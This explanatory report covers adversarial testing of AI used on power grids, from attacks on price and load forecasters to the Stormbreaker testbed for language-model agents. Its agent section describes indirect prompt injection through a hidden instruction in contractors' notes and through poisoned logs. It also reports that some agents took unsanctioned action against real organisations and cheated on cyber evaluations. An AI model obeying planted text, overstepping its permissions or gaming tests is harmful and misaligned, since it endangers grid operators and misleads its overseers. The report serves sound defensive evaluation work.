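Lowering every price by the same amount does not change which hours are cheapest. The mirrored forecast has a smaller average error but makes the factory run at the most expensive times. A test that measured only forecast error would rank these two attacks in the wrong order.

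#### The economic results

Kortmann and Cramer modelled four industrial processes that use electricity to produce metals or chemicals. The table shows how much each one saved in November 2024 compared with running at a constant rate, and how much the mirror attack added to its costs.

| Process | Saving without attack | Added cost, limit of 0.1 | Added cost, limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
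| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At the limit of 0.1, all four processes kept more than 90 per cent of their savings. The hydrogen plant, for example, kept 95 per cent but still lost €40,900 in a month. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate. The other three still saved money, but much less than before.

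The researchers also varied the flexibility of a simpler model factory. Without an attack, the least flexible version saved 3.2 per cent of its electricity costs and the most flexible saved 8.3 per cent. More flexible versions lost more money under attack, but all versions lost about the same share of their savings, except under the strongest attacks.

The season made a larger difference. In summer, the most flexible factory still saved money under the strongest mirror attack, because plentiful solar power gave prices a daily pattern that was hard to reverse. In winter, the same attack removed almost all the savings.

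#### The answer to the title question

A factory that uses demand response is more vulnerable than one that runs at a constant rate, because false price forecasts can change its schedule. But Kortmann and Cramer found that the added risk was small compared with the savings, as long as people were unlikely to notice the changes to the forecasts. An attacker had to make much larger changes to remove the savings altogether.

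This conclusion depends on someone looking at the data. The researchers did not test whether operators would notice changes above 0.1, and a fully automated factory might accept them. They point out that a more sophisticated attack could do more damage than their mirror attack. However, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the forecasting model, which a real attacker would rarely have.

The study measured costs to factories, not effects on the grid. The hydrogen plant could vary its consumption between about 26 and 125 MW while running. If false forecasts led several such plants to run during the same expensive hour, they could add a lot of demand when supply was already tight. Because the plants buy their electricity a day ahead, grid operators would have some time to prepare.

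## Comparing models and checking the scores

The Department of Energy promises "apples-to-apples" comparisons, which require testing every model with the same data, attacker model, perturbation limit, computing effort and definition of failure. The Department has not published the conditions it uses.

### What has to be equal

Both models should be tested on the same cases, and neither should have been trained on them. If each vendor picks its own recordings, a utility may compare one model's results on easy faults with another's results on hard ones.

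Testers should also give the attacker the same knowledge and access in each test, but use the best attack they can find on each model, even if the attacks differ. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, researchers prepared an attack against a neural network and tried it on several other detectors of grid cyberattacks. A detector that ran on a simulated quantum computer looked the most robust, keeping 89 per cent of its F1 score. When the researchers attacked it directly, its score fell from 0.56 to 0.01. The detectors were weak to begin with, since random guessing scores about 0.50.

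Testers should state the perturbation limit in physical units. Researchers often state it in standard deviations of the training data, which can differ between vendors. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C in one vendor's data and 10 °C in another's, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations allows changes of 0.5 °C in one test and 1 °C in the other.

Computing effort matters because a longer search usually finds more mistakes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a system for comparing attacks. It gives every attack the same budget and counts each time the attack runs the model or calculates a gradient.

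Giving an attack the same query budget against each model can still mislead if the budget is too small. In the quantum study, one black-box attack with about 600 queries per case typically had to change the inputs by 2.70 standard deviations to fool the quantum detector. With about 10,900 queries, it needed only 0.42, compared with 0.72 for a neural network. The larger budget reversed the order of the two models. Testers should keep raising the budget until neither model's score falls any further.

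The definition of failure depends on the model's job. If a relay classifier mistakes one kind of short circuit for another, the breaker may still open, so a utility might count only missed faults. But a model can then score well by raising an alarm every time. Under one attack in the quantum study, the share of cyberattacks a detector caught fell by only 4 percentage points, but it flagged every normal recording as an attack. For a load forecaster used after a blackout, failure could mean a restoration plan the generators cannot carry out, as in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*.

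### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose testers try two fault classifiers on 500 cases each, with and without an attack.

| Invented comparison | Model A | Model B | Difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 96% | 94% | 2 points in A's favour | ±2.7 points |
| Attacked inputs | 60% | 78% | 18 points in B's favour | ±5.6 points |

For two independent samples of *n* cases, the margin of error is

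1.96 × √[*p*(A)(1 − *p*(A))/*n* + *p*(B)(1 − *p*(B))/*n*]

where *p* is the share of cases each model gets right. B's true lead under attack is probably between about 12 and 24 points. A's lead on unaltered inputs could easily be chance.

If testers give both models the same 500 cases, they can often compare them more precisely by looking only at the cases on which the models disagree. Suppose A alone is right on 15 unaltered cases and B alone on 5. A still leads by 2 points, but the margin of error is now 1.96 × √(15 + 5 − 10²/500)/500, or about 1.7 points, so A's lead is just large enough to be convincing.

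These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Recordings from the same storm resemble one another, so 500 recordings from three storms contain much less information than 500 from separate events. The quantum study had 78,368 rows of data from only 15 files, so the researchers concluded that they effectively had 15 samples for judging how a detector would perform on a new file.

Testers also have to agree on the denominator. Some researchers count an attack as successful only if the model was right beforehand. A was right on 480 unaltered cases and withstood the attack on 300 of them, or 62.5 per cent. B withstood it on 390 of 470, or 83.0 per cent. Using this denominator raises B's lead from 18 points to 20.5.

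### Why the average can mislead

A utility might combine the two scores by estimating how many inputs an attacker will alter. If that share is *q*, the models' overall accuracy is

A: 96 − 36*q* per cent
B: 94 − 16*q* per cent

The two are equal when *q* is 0.1. B is therefore better on average only if more than 10 per cent of inputs are under attack. Few utilities would expect that many, so the calculation seems to favour A.

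But this average treats every mistake as equally harmful, and an attacker can wait until a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose each model classifies 10,000 events a year and an attacker alters 20 of them, all when the grid is short of reserves. A makes about 407 mistakes and B about 603. If an ordinary mistake costs $500 and a mistake during an attack costs $100,000, A's mistakes cost about $1 million and B's about $740,000. B is cheaper if a mistake during an attack costs more than about $28,000, even though only 0.2 per cent of inputs are altered.

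The attacker can also choose the case. B's score of 78 per cent gives all 500 cases equal weight, but an attacker with a copy of B could find out in advance which kinds of event it gets wrong and wait for one of those. Their success rate could then be much higher than 22 per cent.

### When a robustness score is too high

A robustness score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers had quickly found faults in the tests of most published defences. They wrote a checklist of common errors, but warned that a useless defence could still pass every item.

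#### Weak attacks

An attack may fail because it takes too few steps, uses the wrong step size or contains a software bug. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks:

- Doubling the number of steps should not cause noticeably more mistakes.
- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
- Raising the perturbation limit should never make the model look more robust.
- With a very large limit, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
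- Random noise should not find mistakes that the attack missed.

The quantum study has an example of the third problem. One conventional detector kept 69 per cent of its F1 score when the attack used the full limit of 0.5 standard deviations, but only 24 per cent when it used 0.1. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

The choice of software can affect an attack's score as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, scoring each by how close it came to the best result from any of them. One version of PGD scored 90.9 per cent with one library's code and 26 per cent with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library behind Oak Ridge's Lantern. Such gaps often came from differences in the number of restarts or the loss function. Mjölnir users therefore need to know which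 library and settings the platform uses, as well as which attacks.

Using several different attacks also helps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks, sharply lowered the scores of many models that had seemed reliable. Testers should count a case as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 100 of 500 cases, with no overlap. The model scores 80 per cent against each attack but withstands both on only 60 per cent of cases. *Auto-ART* cites a comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing even where the average had improved.

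#### Hidden gradients

Some defences hide the gradient that PGD follows but leave the model just as easy to fool.

Suppose a developer rounds the output of the invented load forecaster, 300 + 8*t* + 0.6*y*, to the nearest 10 MW. At 30 °C, after a day at 900 MW, it predicts 1,080 MW. A tiny change to either input does not alter the rounded forecast, so every slope is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and finds no error. But an attacker who adds 1 °C and 10 MW to the inputs gets a forecast of 1,090 MW.

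Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on this effect. In some, the gradient was missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. In others it varied at random, or became too small or too large to use.

The main check is to run a gradient-free attack. If it finds more mistakes than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is faulty. Testers can also prepare altered inputs on a similar model without the defence, or replace the troublesome step when they calculate the gradient. If they ignore the rounding in the example, the slopes of 8 and 0.6 reappear and PGD works again.

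These checks can expose a hidden gradient but cannot rule one out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that shows none of five common warning signs but is still unsound. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound. Gradient-free attacks can fail too, particularly against models that add random noise to their calculations.

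#### Attacks that ignore the defence

A new defence may stop existing attacks only because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. A tester can check this by studying the defence, working out why the usual attacks fail and building one that avoids the problem. The tester needs access to the whole system, including any filter that screens the model's inputs.

This is difficult even for specialists. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports successful attacks on 13 published defences whose developers had tried to adapt their own attacks. No single strategy would have defeated all 13, which suggests that an automated platform with a fixed list of attacks will miss some weaknesses.

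Privacy tests have the same problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers often tested defences against reconstruction of training data with fixed attacks and settings, and that simple adaptations of the attacks recovered much more data. The paper also gives evidence that protecting a model against reconstruction tends to make it less robust to evasion. A vendor could hide this tradeoff by submitting one version of a model for the privacy test and another for the evasion test, so both scores should come from the same version.

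### A study of smart-grid attack detection

A model can also score too well when its test data are too similar to its training data, because it has already been trained on something close to the test answers. Researchers call this data leakage, which is unrelated to privacy leaks.

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues measured how much this inflates the scores of AI that detects attacks on power grids (*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, 2026). They divided recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements into 1,529 half-second windows. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each window as normal operation or one of five types of attack. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the six categories.

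| How the researchers separated training and test data | Score |
|---|---|
| Shuffled all the windows at random | 0.96 |
| Kept neighbouring windows together in blocks | 0.93 |
| Trained on earlier data and tested on the next block, eight times | 0.88 on average (0.77 to 0.97) |
| Trained on the first 75% of each recording and tested on the rest | 0.80 |

Shuffling splits nearly identical neighbouring windows between the training and test data. Keeping neighbouring windows together removed this leakage and lowered the score by 0.03. Hoque and colleagues attribute the larger falls to changes in the data over time, which a detector in use would also face.

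Shuffling also changed the ranking of models. On shuffled data, a neural network given five consecutive windows scored 0.99, the highest of five models. On later data it scored 0.87, slightly below the random forest and another tree-based model. The top four models on the later data were within 0.03 of each other, too close to choose between on accuracy alone.

Even the lower scores may be too high. The researchers who made the original dataset recorded each type of attack in a separate session, so a model could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. Separating the data by time does not prevent this.

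The size of the problem varies between datasets. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, 46 per cent of test rows had a near-copy in the training data. Holding out whole files cut the best detector's score from 0.905 to 0.594. On two simulated grids without near-copies, holding out whole days lowered scores by less than 0.03.

#### Attacks the measurements do not reveal

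Hoque and colleagues then used a simulated grid with 14 connection points to find out what information a detector needs. One version of the detector used features of the network messages, another used the residuals from the grid's bad-data check, and a third used both. The researchers set each version to raise false alarms on about 5 per cent of normal cases.

| Share of attacks detected | Network messages | Measurement residuals | Both |
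|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal messages, measurements left consistent | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| False readings that break the laws of physics | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| False readings that obey the laws of physics | 6% | 7% | 6% |

A detection rate of 6 or 7 per cent is about the same as the false-alarm rate, so those detectors had learned nothing useful about the attack. The measurement residuals did not reveal abnormal messages or false readings that obeyed the laws of physics. A more powerful model would not have helped, because the inputs lacked the necessary information. The researchers simulated the network messages on this grid, but found a similar limit in real control traffic. A detector that used only message headers caught 98 per cent of attacks that blocked reports but 11 per cent of those that changed a reported value, because headers do not contain the values.

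Other information can expose some of the hidden attacks. Hoque and colleagues tried one check that looked for unexpected changes over time and another that compared the estimated state of the grid with the patterns produced by normal loads. When the attacker altered a voltage angle by only 0.02 degrees per step, the time check caught 10 per cent of attacks on the small grid and the pattern check caught all of them. On a grid with 118 connection points, they caught 14 and 48 per cent respectively, so an attacker who made small changes at each step could still escape both.

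The study also supports the case for adapted attacks. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so the researchers ran PGD on a substitute neural network and used the altered inputs on the random forest. This lowered the forest's score from 0.96 to 0.80, no better than a random search, which lowered it to 0.79. An attack that queried the forest itself lowered the score to 0.67, or 0.34 if the attacker could also alter the network features. Unlike these attacks, one constrained by the physics of the grid lowered a detector's score on the simulated grid from 0.97 to 0.33.

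### The case for a shared platform

A shared platform could make vendors' results comparable. At present, one vendor might report its model's accuracy at a single perturbation limit, while another reports the average change needed to fool its model. A utility with no machine-learning specialists could not convert one figure into the other, and would struggle to spot a hidden gradient or a faulty attack. Livermore could build checks for such flaws into the platform, so that each utility would not need its own.

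Uploading the actual model should also save testers the work of rebuilding it. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as testing them. An outside tester also has less reason than a vendor to stop after the first weak attack.

The drawback is that vendors may tune their models to the platform's tests, for example by using its attacks in adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same attack used to train it is likely to overstate its robustness, even if that attack was the strongest available before training.

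Repeated uploads can inflate a score without any deliberate tuning. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would withstand 70 per cent of attacks in the long run. On 500 cases, chance typically moves a score by about 2 points. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 74 per cent on average, so a vendor that reports only that version gains about 4 points without improving the model.

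Livermore could reduce both problems by limiting uploads, keeping some test cases and attacks secret, and replacing them regularly. It should still publish the attacker model, perturbation limit and definition of failure, because users cannot interpret a score without them. New tests would make old scores harder to compare with new ones, so Livermore would have to retest earlier models. Retesting could conflict with a utility's request to delete its model after the test.

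The Department has not said whether Mjölnir has any of these safeguards. It calls Stormbreaker a "dynamic" testbed, which may help with a similar weakness in fixed language-model benchmarks, but it does not describe Mjölnir's tests as dynamic.

On balance, a shared platform is better than leaving each vendor to choose its own tests, even if some vendors learn to do well on it. Common tests can expose weak models and save small utilities a lot of work. They are less reliable for choosing between the top few models, whose developers may have prepared for the same attacks. For a model that can disconnect a power line, the utility should also pay for an adapted attack that the vendor has not seen.

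## Testing language models and AI agents with Stormbreaker

A load forecaster takes a fixed set of numbers and returns another number, while a large language model accepts almost any text and answers in text. An AI agent uses a language model to choose an action, carries it out through a tool such as a database query or a command to a device, reads the result and chooses again. It may do this dozens of times during a task, so a small early mistake can affect everything that follows.

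CESER and Livermore announced Stormbreaker on 16 July 2026 to extend Mjölnir to language models and AI agents. Its intended users are much the same as Mjölnir's and include utilities, grid operators and national laboratories.

Stormbreaker also has a wider purpose than Mjölnir, in which the model is the target of an attack. The Department of Energy wants Stormbreaker's users to learn how well a model could help both defenders and attackers. A utility might therefore test a language model that it has no plans to use.

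### Why a fixed set of questions is not enough

The Department lists six things that affect how a language model or agent behaves:

- the underlying model
- the system instructions, which the developer writes and which apply to every task
- the user's prompt
- skill guidance, such as a written procedure for a particular job
- the tools available
- the environment in which the system works

A standard benchmark gives different models the same questions, so only the model varies. The Department accepts that this is useful for comparing models, but objects that a good score may not predict how a system will perform once a utility connects it to the utility's own tools and equipment.

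*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that run computer networks. It argues that a high score on fixed prompts shows only that a model can write plausible operational text. Running the agent in a controlled copy of the network is a stronger test, because a repair that looks safe in writing may fail when the agent tries it.

### Configuration transfer

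In configuration transfer, testers change one or more components of the system and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. Suppose a utility wants an agent to find a relay whose settings someone has changed. The testers try every combination of short or detailed instructions, general or specialised tools, and two simulated substations with equipment from different vendors. They run each of the eight configurations 20 times, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

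| Invented experiment: successes in 20 runs | Substation A | Substation B |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions, general tools | 8 | 7 |
| Detailed instructions, general tools | 10 | 9 |
| Short instructions, specialised tools | 16 | 7 |
| Detailed instructions, specialised tools | 18 | 9 |

To isolate the effect of the instructions, the testers compare all 80 runs that used the detailed version with all 80 that used the short one. The agent succeeded in 46 runs (57.5 per cent) with the detailed version and 38 (47.5 per cent) with the short one. Both groups contain the same mix of tools and substations, so these can't explain the 10-point difference, but chance could, because the margin of error is about 15 points.

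The same calculation for the tools gives 50 successes against 34, an average gain of 20 points. That average is misleading, because the specialised tools raised the success rate from 45 to 85 per cent in substation A and made no difference in substation B. When the effect of one component depends on another, statisticians call it an interaction. Its size here is

(85 − 45) − (40 − 40) = 40 points

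with a margin of error of about 29 points. The specialised tools may not work with the second vendor's relays.

Testers who changed one component at a time would miss how the tools and the substation interact. With short instructions and general tools in substation A, the agent succeeded 8 times. Switching to specialised tools added 8 successes, while moving to substation B instead subtracted 1. Testers would therefore expect 15 successes with specialised tools in substation B, but the agent managed only 7.

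Testing every combination of two options for each of the Department's six factors would require 64 configurations, or 1,280 runs at 20 per configuration. A utility can reduce the number of runs by fixing whatever it has already decided, such as the model, and varying only the components that might change after installation.

### Tests on substations and industrial controllers

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) shows how much the tools can matter. It tested five language models on 81 security tasks involving digital substations. Thirty tasks used configuration files, 30 used recorded network traffic, and 21 required the agent to work with an emulated substation device over a network. On tasks that involved changing the device, the researchers checked its internal state instead of relying on the agent's account.

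OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall success rate of 86.4 per cent. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 reached 76.6 per cent and the small GPT-5 nano 43.3 per cent. The researchers also compared agents that had specialised substation tools with agents that relied mainly on a general command line, and found the largest difference on the live device.

| Success on live tasks | Without specialised tools | With specialised tools |
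|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Without the tools, Qwen3.5 was the worst of the five, well behind GPT-5 nano. With them, it beat GPT-5 nano by 25 points. This supports the Department's case against varying only the model, because the models' ranking depended on which set of tools they used. The effect of the tools also varied by type of task. They raised GPT-5.1's score by 38 points on the live device but lowered it by 1 point on configuration files.

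Keppler and colleagues report average success rates of 77.8 per cent with the tools and 58.1 per cent without. Their model-by-model results average 83.4 and 65.3 per cent, and they do not explain the discrepancy, but the gain is close to 20 points either way. More seriously, the device was emulated software, so the results may not apply to the proprietary software in a vendor's relay. The models tested are also well behind the best now available.

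Such tests can be cheap. GPT-5.1 typically took 25 seconds and cost 3 cents per run, so 1,280 similar runs would cost about $38.

#### From a command to a physical effect

A device can accept a command without any change in the physical process it controls. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction with four commercial programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial equipment. They connected each controller to four simulated processes and gave a harmful physical goal to agents based on five families of language models. The agents started with network access to the controller but did not know how it was set up.

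The agents achieved their goal and sustained it for the required time in 75 of 240 runs (31 per cent). In 98 runs they never read valid data from the controller. In another 62 they changed a value that the process used but could not sustain the intended effect. If the test had counted changing such a value as success, it would have recorded at least 137 successes.

Every pairing of controller and process had at least one success, so no setup was completely resistant. Among runs in which an agent had changed a relevant value, 64.0 per cent achieved the goal when the agent could see more of the process, compared with 44.2 per cent when it could see less. Testers using Stormbreaker should therefore record what the agent can observe as well as what it can control.

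### Limit discovery

Limit discovery makes a task harder in steps until the model fails. Suppose an agent has to pick out which of several simultaneous control-room alarms needs attention first. The testers keep the model, instructions and tools the same and increase only the number of alarms. The last column shows the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence.

| Invented test: simultaneous alarms | Successes in 20 runs | Failure rate could be as high as |
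|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 19 | 22% |
| 20 | 12 | 61% |
| 40 | 3 | 96% |

The agent starts to fail often somewhere between 10 and 20 alarms. The testers could narrow this range with more runs at 12, 14 and 16. The single failure at 10 alarms is weak evidence of a decline, because an agent that was equally reliable at 5 and 10 could easily fail once at 10.

Even the perfect score at 5 alarms is weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent, so the test rules out only failure rates above that. At a 14 per cent failure rate, an agent handling ten groups of alarms a day would average more than one mistake a day. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, the testers would need 299 runs without a failure.

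Published tests often have far fewer runs per configuration. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) combines methods similar to both of Stormbreaker's. Seven models wrote control software for simulated equipment, on five tasks of increasing difficulty with four levels of feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate but did not solve everything. Smaller models that run on a user's own computer did much worse. The 420 runs average only three for each combination of model, task and feedback. Three successes out of three would rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, so the study is better for comparing models overall than for finding the point where any one of them fails.

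#### Finding the wrong limit

An agent may run out of computing budget before it reaches the limit of its ability. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. In the alarm test, an agent that appears to reach its limit at 20 alarms might handle 30 with a larger budget.

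An agent can also get stuck on a part of the test that has little to do with the skill being tested. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model failed to complete a simulated attack on an OT system because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. The failure was therefore little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

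### Hidden instructions and harmful actions

Agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, an attack that does not work on a load forecaster. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and may treat a sentence in the data as an instruction. An attacker who can put text in a maintenance log, an email or a device label can redirect the agent without changing its software. SecurityWeek has reported an attack of this general kind, "Ghostjacking", which used poisoned logs against AI agents.

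In a hypothetical test, the alarm-sorting agent also reads contractors' notes and has permission to close alarms. The testers add a sentence to one note telling the agent to close every alarm from one substation. They run the same task 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it.

| Invented result, 20 runs each | Ordinary notes | Notes with a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ranked the other alarms correctly | 19 | 19 |
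| Agent closed the substation's alarms | 0 | 6 |

A benchmark that scored only the ranking would miss the attack. *ADMITBench* (2026) likewise says that completing a task does not mean an industrial agent behaved safely. It cites two tests that measure more than task success. AgentDojo gives agents untrusted data containing hidden instructions, and ToolEmu imitates high-stakes tools to find risky behaviour without doing real damage.

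The attacker model has to change too. For a forecaster, testers can limit an attack to changing each temperature reading by at most 2 °C, but no similar scale exists for text. Testers should instead state which fields the attacker can write to, how much text fits in them and whether the attacker knows the agent's instructions.

An agent's tools determine how much harm a successful attack can do. If the agent can only read alarms, a hidden instruction might make it give an operator bad advice. If it can also change relay settings, the same instruction might disconnect customers or leave a line without protection. Testers can run the same attack with both sets of permissions to measure the difference.

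Agents can also take harmful actions when nobody is attacking them. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers therefore need to isolate the agent from real systems and read the record of its actions, because the agent may have reached the right answer in an unacceptable way.

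The Department's announcement does not mention hidden instructions or explain how Stormbreaker isolates agents. It also does not name the models, tools or simulated environments that the testbed supports. A utility should ask about these before planning a test.

### C2E2 and other defensive uses

Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2), Sandia's AI-FORTS project, is an example of what a utility might want to test. Its language models only prepare the data, and a second machine-learning model detects and locates cyber threats.

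The second model needs data on how equipment is connected and what it measures. In Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*, project leader Georgios Fragkos explained that language models can work from a text file describing the components, their locations and connections, and the physical and network data. Preparing such data by hand took Fragkos two months, and the resulting system detected threats with 85 per cent accuracy. When language models prepare the data, training takes a couple of hours and accuracy is 95 per cent.

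The time saving is impressive, but the accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. As in membership inference, false alarms can far outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. If a system correctly classified 95 per cent of both attack and normal periods, and 10 of 10,000 periods contained an attack, only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

The language model can also hallucinate, or invent data. According to the Department of Energy, this could cause the system to miss a real cyberattack or report one that does not exist. A mistake in the first stage might be hard to notice, because the second model would receive a clean-looking dataset. Sandia plans to study hallucinations next, and Fragkos wants to make them visible and measurable before testing the system with a utility.

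Both of Stormbreaker's methods would suit this work, although neither Sandia nor the Department has reported using them on C2E2. In configuration transfer, testers could change the language model or the description of the grid while keeping the second model the same. In limit discovery, they could keep adding equipment to the description, or removing connections from it, until the system started placing threats in the wrong location.

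Some defensive tools also need an attacker's skills. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA, the lab's agent that uses Anthropic's Claude to recreate known attacks so that defenders can check their protections. In a simulated water-treatment plant, defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, while recreating such an attack would normally take weeks. A utility could not judge a tool like this by its defensive results alone, because the same ability could also help an intruder.

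### How quickly a fixed test goes out of date

AISI's tests show how quickly a benchmark can become too easy for models. Its researchers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models attempt multi-step attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Cooling Tower | The newest models completed 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps on average |
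| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview did not finish |
| May | Cooling Tower | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra finished in all 12 attempts |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the improvement between April and May came from a newer version of the same model. A utility could therefore see a language model's abilities change even though its name stays the same. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

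Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company network, not a power system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range to date, with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The models solved it the first time AISI tested them, though the institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

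| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models no longer differ in success rate on the range, only in time and cost. Their success rates require careful interpretation because GPT-6 Astra's perfect rate counts only the runs that finished. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark score depends on which runs it includes.

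The result does not mean that anyone with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a utility, because AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But these conditions cannot explain all of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was tested under them too.

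Limit discovery handles this problem better than a fixed benchmark, because testers can add a harder step when a model passes the last one. Adding more alarms to a simulated control room is easy, but building a realistic network with active defenders takes months. Realistic tests can also be expensive to repeat. On CritBench's short tasks, 1,280 runs would cost $38 in total, but at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, the same number would cost about $215,000.

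## Deciding whether to use, restrict or repair the model

Before a utility sees the test results, it should write down the largest error it can tolerate. Otherwise, staff who want the model may be tempted to raise the limit.

The utility has five main options:

| Decision | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| Use the model | Even the worst error found under a realistic attack does little harm in the grid simulation |
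| Use it only to advise an operator | Errors could do harm, but a person has the time and information to notice them |
| Use it within fixed limits, with a fallback | Errors do harm only above a known size or in known conditions, and an independent check can detect them |
| Repair and retest it | The failures have a cause the developer can fix, such as heavy reliance on one sensor |
| Reject it | A realistic attack does serious harm that neither limits nor repairs prevent, or a simpler method works nearly as well |

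The comparison with simpler methods should come early. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies advise operators to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before they turn to AI.

Having an operator review the output is a limited safeguard. A relay acts in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to review its decision. Even with more time, people who rely on AI may miss what it misses and lose the skill to run equipment without it, as CISA warns. Testers can measure how well operators catch bad outputs by mixing outputs produced under attack with ordinary ones and counting how many the operators question.

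Reviewing outputs also does little about privacy leaks. If a model reveals customer data, the utility has to restrict who can query it or ask the developer to retrain it with a privacy defence.

### An invented case

Suppose a utility has bought forecaster B from the earlier example. An attacker with access to four weather stations could lower its evening forecast by 7 per cent, or about 70 MW at an evening peak of about 1,000 MW. Without an attack, the model's largest underestimate in the past two years was 35 MW. Together the two errors could reach 105 MW, but the utility keeps only 90 MW of reserve for forecast errors, so it can't use the model without restrictions.

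Planners already review each forecast. The testers show them 20 attacked forecasts among ordinary ones, and the planners question only six, so review alone is not enough. The vendor offers an adversarially trained version of the model but needs four months to produce it.

The utility still has an older, simpler forecast that does not use the four exposed stations. Its largest error in two years was 45 MW too low. The engineers propose using the simpler forecast whenever the two differ by more than 40 MW. The largest possible shortfall is then

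demand − forecast used = (demand − simpler forecast) + (simpler forecast − forecast used) ≤ 45 + 40 = 85 MW

which is within the reserve. This limit holds for any change to the four stations, including attacks the testers never tried. The 70 MW test result gives no such guarantee. The limit does assume that the attacker cannot reach the simpler forecast's inputs and that its errors will be no larger than before. In past data, the rule would have replaced the AI forecast on about nine evenings a year without any attack, so it costs little accuracy.

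The written decision might read:

| Part of the invented decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Forecaster B, version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Permitted use | Day-ahead evening forecasts, but not restoration after a blackout |
| Limits | Use the simpler forecast if the two differ by more than 40 MW or if less than 90 MW of reserve is available |
| Evidence | 70 MW error in a grey-box attack on four stations, up to 2 °C each; total shortfall of at most 85 MW with the limit |
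| Remaining risk | An attacker who reaches other stations could mislead both forecasts |
| Repair | Vendor to supply an adversarially trained version within four months, for a full retest |
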